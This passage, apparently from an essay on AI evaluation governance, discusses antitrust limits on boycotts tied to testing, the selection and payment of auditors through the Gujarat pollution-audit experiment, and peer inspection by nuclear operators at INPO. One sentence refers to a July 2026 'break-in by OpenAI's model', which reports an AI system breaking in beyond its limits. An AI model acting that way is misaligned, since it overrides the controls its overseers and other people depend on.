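A test can still break the law if companies use it to shut out a rival. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had twice refused its burner a seal of approval. It alleged that the association's tests weren't objective, that competitors influenced them, and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. The organisers of an AI test would be safer with an independent tester, published rules and the same terms for every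 developer. They should also keep each developer's launch dates from its competitors, especially when testing before release.

This limits who can impose the penalty in the six-developer game. If five developers agreed to refuse business to the sixth until it took the test, they would be acting rather like the gas companies. A hospital or government agency that decided on its own to buy only tested models would be in a much stronger legal position.

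### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Joining a common evaluation means less if a developer can choose a lenient auditor. Suppose five honest auditors would find 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 serious problems at the same developer, because some search more thoroughly than others. An auditor picked at random would find 5 on average. A developer that knows the auditors' habits can hire the least thorough one and report 2, without anybody lying. Auditors who want the next contract also have a reason to search less thoroughly.

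Economists have tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories had to hire a private firm to audit their emissions each year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers checked these auditors by repeating a sample of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

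Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

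The experiment changed the assignment, pay and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A factory's smoke is also easier to measure twice than a company's safety controls. But the repeat measurements did much to make false reports risky, and a common protocol makes them possible in AI too. A second tester can put the same questions to the same version of a model.

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a regulator-run pool, business customers and an industry levy, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Changing the payer wouldn't remove all the pressure, because even an assessor that charges nothing needs the developer's permission to see its next model.

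Developers are trying some safeguards of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards under rules that cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interest in the company, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. It also lets reviewers publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. These are sensible steps, and Anthropic's goes further than anything in the White House accord. But in both cases, the company or a body attached to it selects the examiners.

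Audits were compulsory for Gujarat's factories, so they couldn't refuse an assigned auditor, but an AI developer that has volunteered can leave. If a stricter auditor raised the cost of joining from 10 to 15 in the six-developer game, a developer would need a 50% chance of being decisive to justify joining, and a penalty of 12 on outsiders would no longer be enough to make every developer join. The designers of a voluntary scheme may therefore have to choose between a demanding audit and getting every developer to join, unless a customer or a government heavily penalizes those that stay out.

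### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which King and Lenox contrasted with Responsible Care, sends American nuclear operators strict examiners whom they don't individually choose. The operators founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and all of them joined. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant roughly every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the regulator against all the operators.

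Shared danger can be a weak motive for a company to accept inspection. Suppose an accident at any of six companies would cost each of them 30, and strict inspection lowers a company's own chance of an accident from 10% to 2%. Inspecting one company then saves each of the six about 2.4, or 14.4 in total. If the inspected company has to pay 10 for the inspection, the industry gains overall but that company loses, so each company has a reason to want the others inspected instead.

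INPO dealt with this by making sure operators faced consequences for poor performance. A bad grade embarrassed a chief executive in front of the only people who fully understood it. The industry's mutual insurer charged higher premiums to plants with poor grades, and the federal regulator could shut a plant down. Trout's proposed insurance mutual for AI companies would copy part of this system.

AI developers can also be harmed by each other's accidents, though only partly in the way utilities can. The break-in by OpenAI's model in July 2026, for example, strengthened the case for laws that would bind all of them. But Google or Anthropic might gain business from a disaster at OpenAI, whereas a utility couldn't take over a neighbour's customers after an accident. AI developers will probably share an interest only in preventing accidents bad enough to frighten customers away from AI altogether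 or to bring in severe laws.

INPO's private grades also offer a compromise for developers that fear a public ranking. An AI institute could run one protocol on every member's models and show the scores only to the chief executives, their insurers and a regulator. That would put pressure on the worst performer without giving its competitors a public score to advertise. But a bank choosing between two chatbots wouldn't see the scores, and the public would have to trust the regulator to act on them.
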